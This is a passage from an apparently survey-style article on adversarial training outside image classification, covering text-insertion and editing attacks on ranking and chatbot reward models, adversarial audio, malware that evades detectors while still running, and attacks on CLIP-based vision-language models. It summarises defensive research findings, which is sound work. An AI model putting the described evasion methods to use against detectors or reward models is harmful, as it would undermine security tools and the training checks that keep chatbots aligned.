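| Training of the ranking model | Average edits needed | Success rate of inserted sentences |
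|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 21.1% |
| Simple letter and word edits | 270 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip word swaps | 202 | 21.8% |
| Inserted text | 112 | 0.2% |
| Combination, including changed vectors | 273 | 0.3% |

Training on only edits or only inserted text did not help against the other kind of attack. Training on both helped against both and slightly improved ordinary ranking, from 61.5 to 62.4, but the editing attack still eventually succeeded 81% of the time.

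Transfer was better in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. Training them on inserted text raised the average number of edits needed from 98 to 163. Tamber and colleagues also used the combined method to train reward models for a chatbot. An AI judge preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained with an ordinary reward model by 4 to 7 percentage points.

### Background noise and adversarial audio

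A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, so a developer can use PGD on it directly. The developer might allow any change below a certain loudness. Adversarial audio is found by search, unlike background noise, which is drawn at random.

In the 2018 workshop paper *Invariant representation learning for robust deep networks*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and noisy copies of them. They then tested the recognisers on distortions that were not used in training. The table gives the percentage of wrong characters, which can exceed 100% because extra characters count as errors. The WSJ recordings are of sentences read aloud from the Wall Street Journal, and the LibriSpeech recordings are from audiobooks.

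| Test recording | WSJ, ordinary | WSJ, noisy copies | LibriSpeech, ordinary | LibriSpeech, noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.2% | 13.0% | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Room echo | 67.5% | 45.9% | 24.1% | 21.0% |
| A second speaker | 130.0% | 83.5% | 91.5% | 32.0% |
| Telephone quality | 70.0% | 64.7% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

The gains carried over to new distortions, but unevenly. Salazar and colleagues then added a penalty for differences between the network's internal features on clean and noisy copies, much like AugMix's consistency term. On LibriSpeech, the penalty cut the error rate to 14.1% on speech with a second speaker and to 3.3% on clean speech. On WSJ, it raised the error rate on telephone-quality speech slightly above that of ordinary training.

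These results do not show that noise training would stop adversarial audio. In a linear model, the attacker's $\sqrt d$ advantage over random noise can be about 126-fold for one second of sound. Salazar and colleagues compared random distortions with adversarial training only on images. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under a one-step attack was 40.6% after ordinary training, 42.6% after training with random changes to brightness and colour, and 4.8% after adversarial training. However, a one-step test can greatly overstate robustness.

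### Programs that must still run

Malware authors have to evade the detector without breaking their program. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Techniques for Generating Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2021) describes two ways to keep the program working. The attacker can change only parts that don't affect its behaviour, or run each altered version in an isolated test environment and discard those that behave differently.

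Many detectors first convert a program into a list of features, such as the system functions it imports. Altering this list directly is easy, but the result may not match any working program. Limiting the size of the change doesn't solve this, because some small changes are impossible and some large ones are easy. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes, for example, that standard tools can add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing an import may require source code that the attacker doesn't have.

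This imbalance allows a guarantee with no counterpart in images. If the attacker can only add features, and adding a feature never lowers the detector's suspicion score, then a malicious program that scores 5 against an alarm threshold of 4 will be caught whatever the attacker adds. The paper proves that such "monotonic" detectors can be robust by design. However, they can never treat an added feature as a sign that a program is harmless.

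Developers can also use adversarial training for malware detectors. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, applied the min-max objective to lists of yes-or-no features, allowing only changes that preserve the malware's function. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) estimates that altering real programs throughout training would have taken about seven years on its equipment, so it altered reports of the programs' behaviour instead, following the same rules a real program would have to obey. Defenders can do this because, unlike attackers, they never have to produce a working program.

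Training a malware detector on programs altered by an attack can still leave it vulnerable to that attack. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) introduced an attack called MalGuise and retrained three Windows malware detectors on examples of it. MalGuise still succeeded against them 51%, 55% and 83% of the time. An attacker free to choose another kind of alteration could do at least as well. One rule for spotting the altered files caught almost all of them, but also flagged more than half of harmless programs.

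Recent papers are more positive. *REPLICANT* (2026) calls adversarial training one of the few defences that have consistently shown robustness in tests. *RoMA* (2025) used it to attribute malware to its source and reports better performance on unaltered files too. Every adversarially trained model in its comparison kept more than 84% accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack, though this was an easier test than PGD, which did more damage to ordinary models.

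### Pictures shown to vision-language models

CLIP uses one network to turn pictures into vectors and another to do the same for text. To classify a picture, it picks the label whose text vector points in the most similar direction. Some chatbots that accept pictures, such as LLaVA, pass the output of CLIP's image network to a language model, as Gupta and Passerone describe. The allowed distortions are the same as for other image classifiers.

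Adversarial training from scratch on CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would take far too much computation, so researchers continue training the already trained image network on attacked images. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) compares three such methods on 13 image collections, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and ten steps of PGD.

| Image network | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy |
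|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 35.6% | 8.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.9% | 9.9% |
| FARE | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The benefit varied greatly between datasets. PMG-AFT reached 35.4% robust accuracy on STL10, which has ten broad classes such as cat and truck, but only 0.4% on a dataset of car models, where it also cut clean accuracy from 52.0% to 16.8%. Training with a larger budget might give more protection, but would probably reduce clean accuracy further.

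Su and Balogh's own method leaves CLIP unchanged. It compares a picture's vector with those of five flipped or rotated copies and corrects the vector if the differences all point the same way. They report 80.9% average robust accuracy. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on clean pictures, but on CIFAR-10 the method scored 91.8% under attack and 79.4% on clean pictures. They explain that the method exploits a flaw in untargeted gradient attacks, and they claim only "nontrivial" robustness against adaptive attacks, so the 80.9% is not comparable with the figures for adversarial training.

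### Which findings from image classifiers recur?

The most consistent similarity with image networks is that protection depends on the distortions used in training. Translation networks failed on unfamiliar typos much as image networks failed on unfamiliar noise, and mixed training helped both. Testing with weak attacks also made text and vision-language defences look stronger than they were, as it had with image classifiers.

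Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in CLIP, as it usually does, but not in many of the text experiments. A shortage of training data might explain the difference, since adversarial training can also improve clean accuracy in image classifiers trained on few pictures. FreeLB's results only partly fit that explanation. On two small tests, BERT gained 3.7 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, but lost about a point on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same. Another possible reason is that small changes to word vectors act mainly as regularisation. But Li's version, which didn't limit the size of the changes, also improved clean accuracy, so small changes cannot be the whole explanation.
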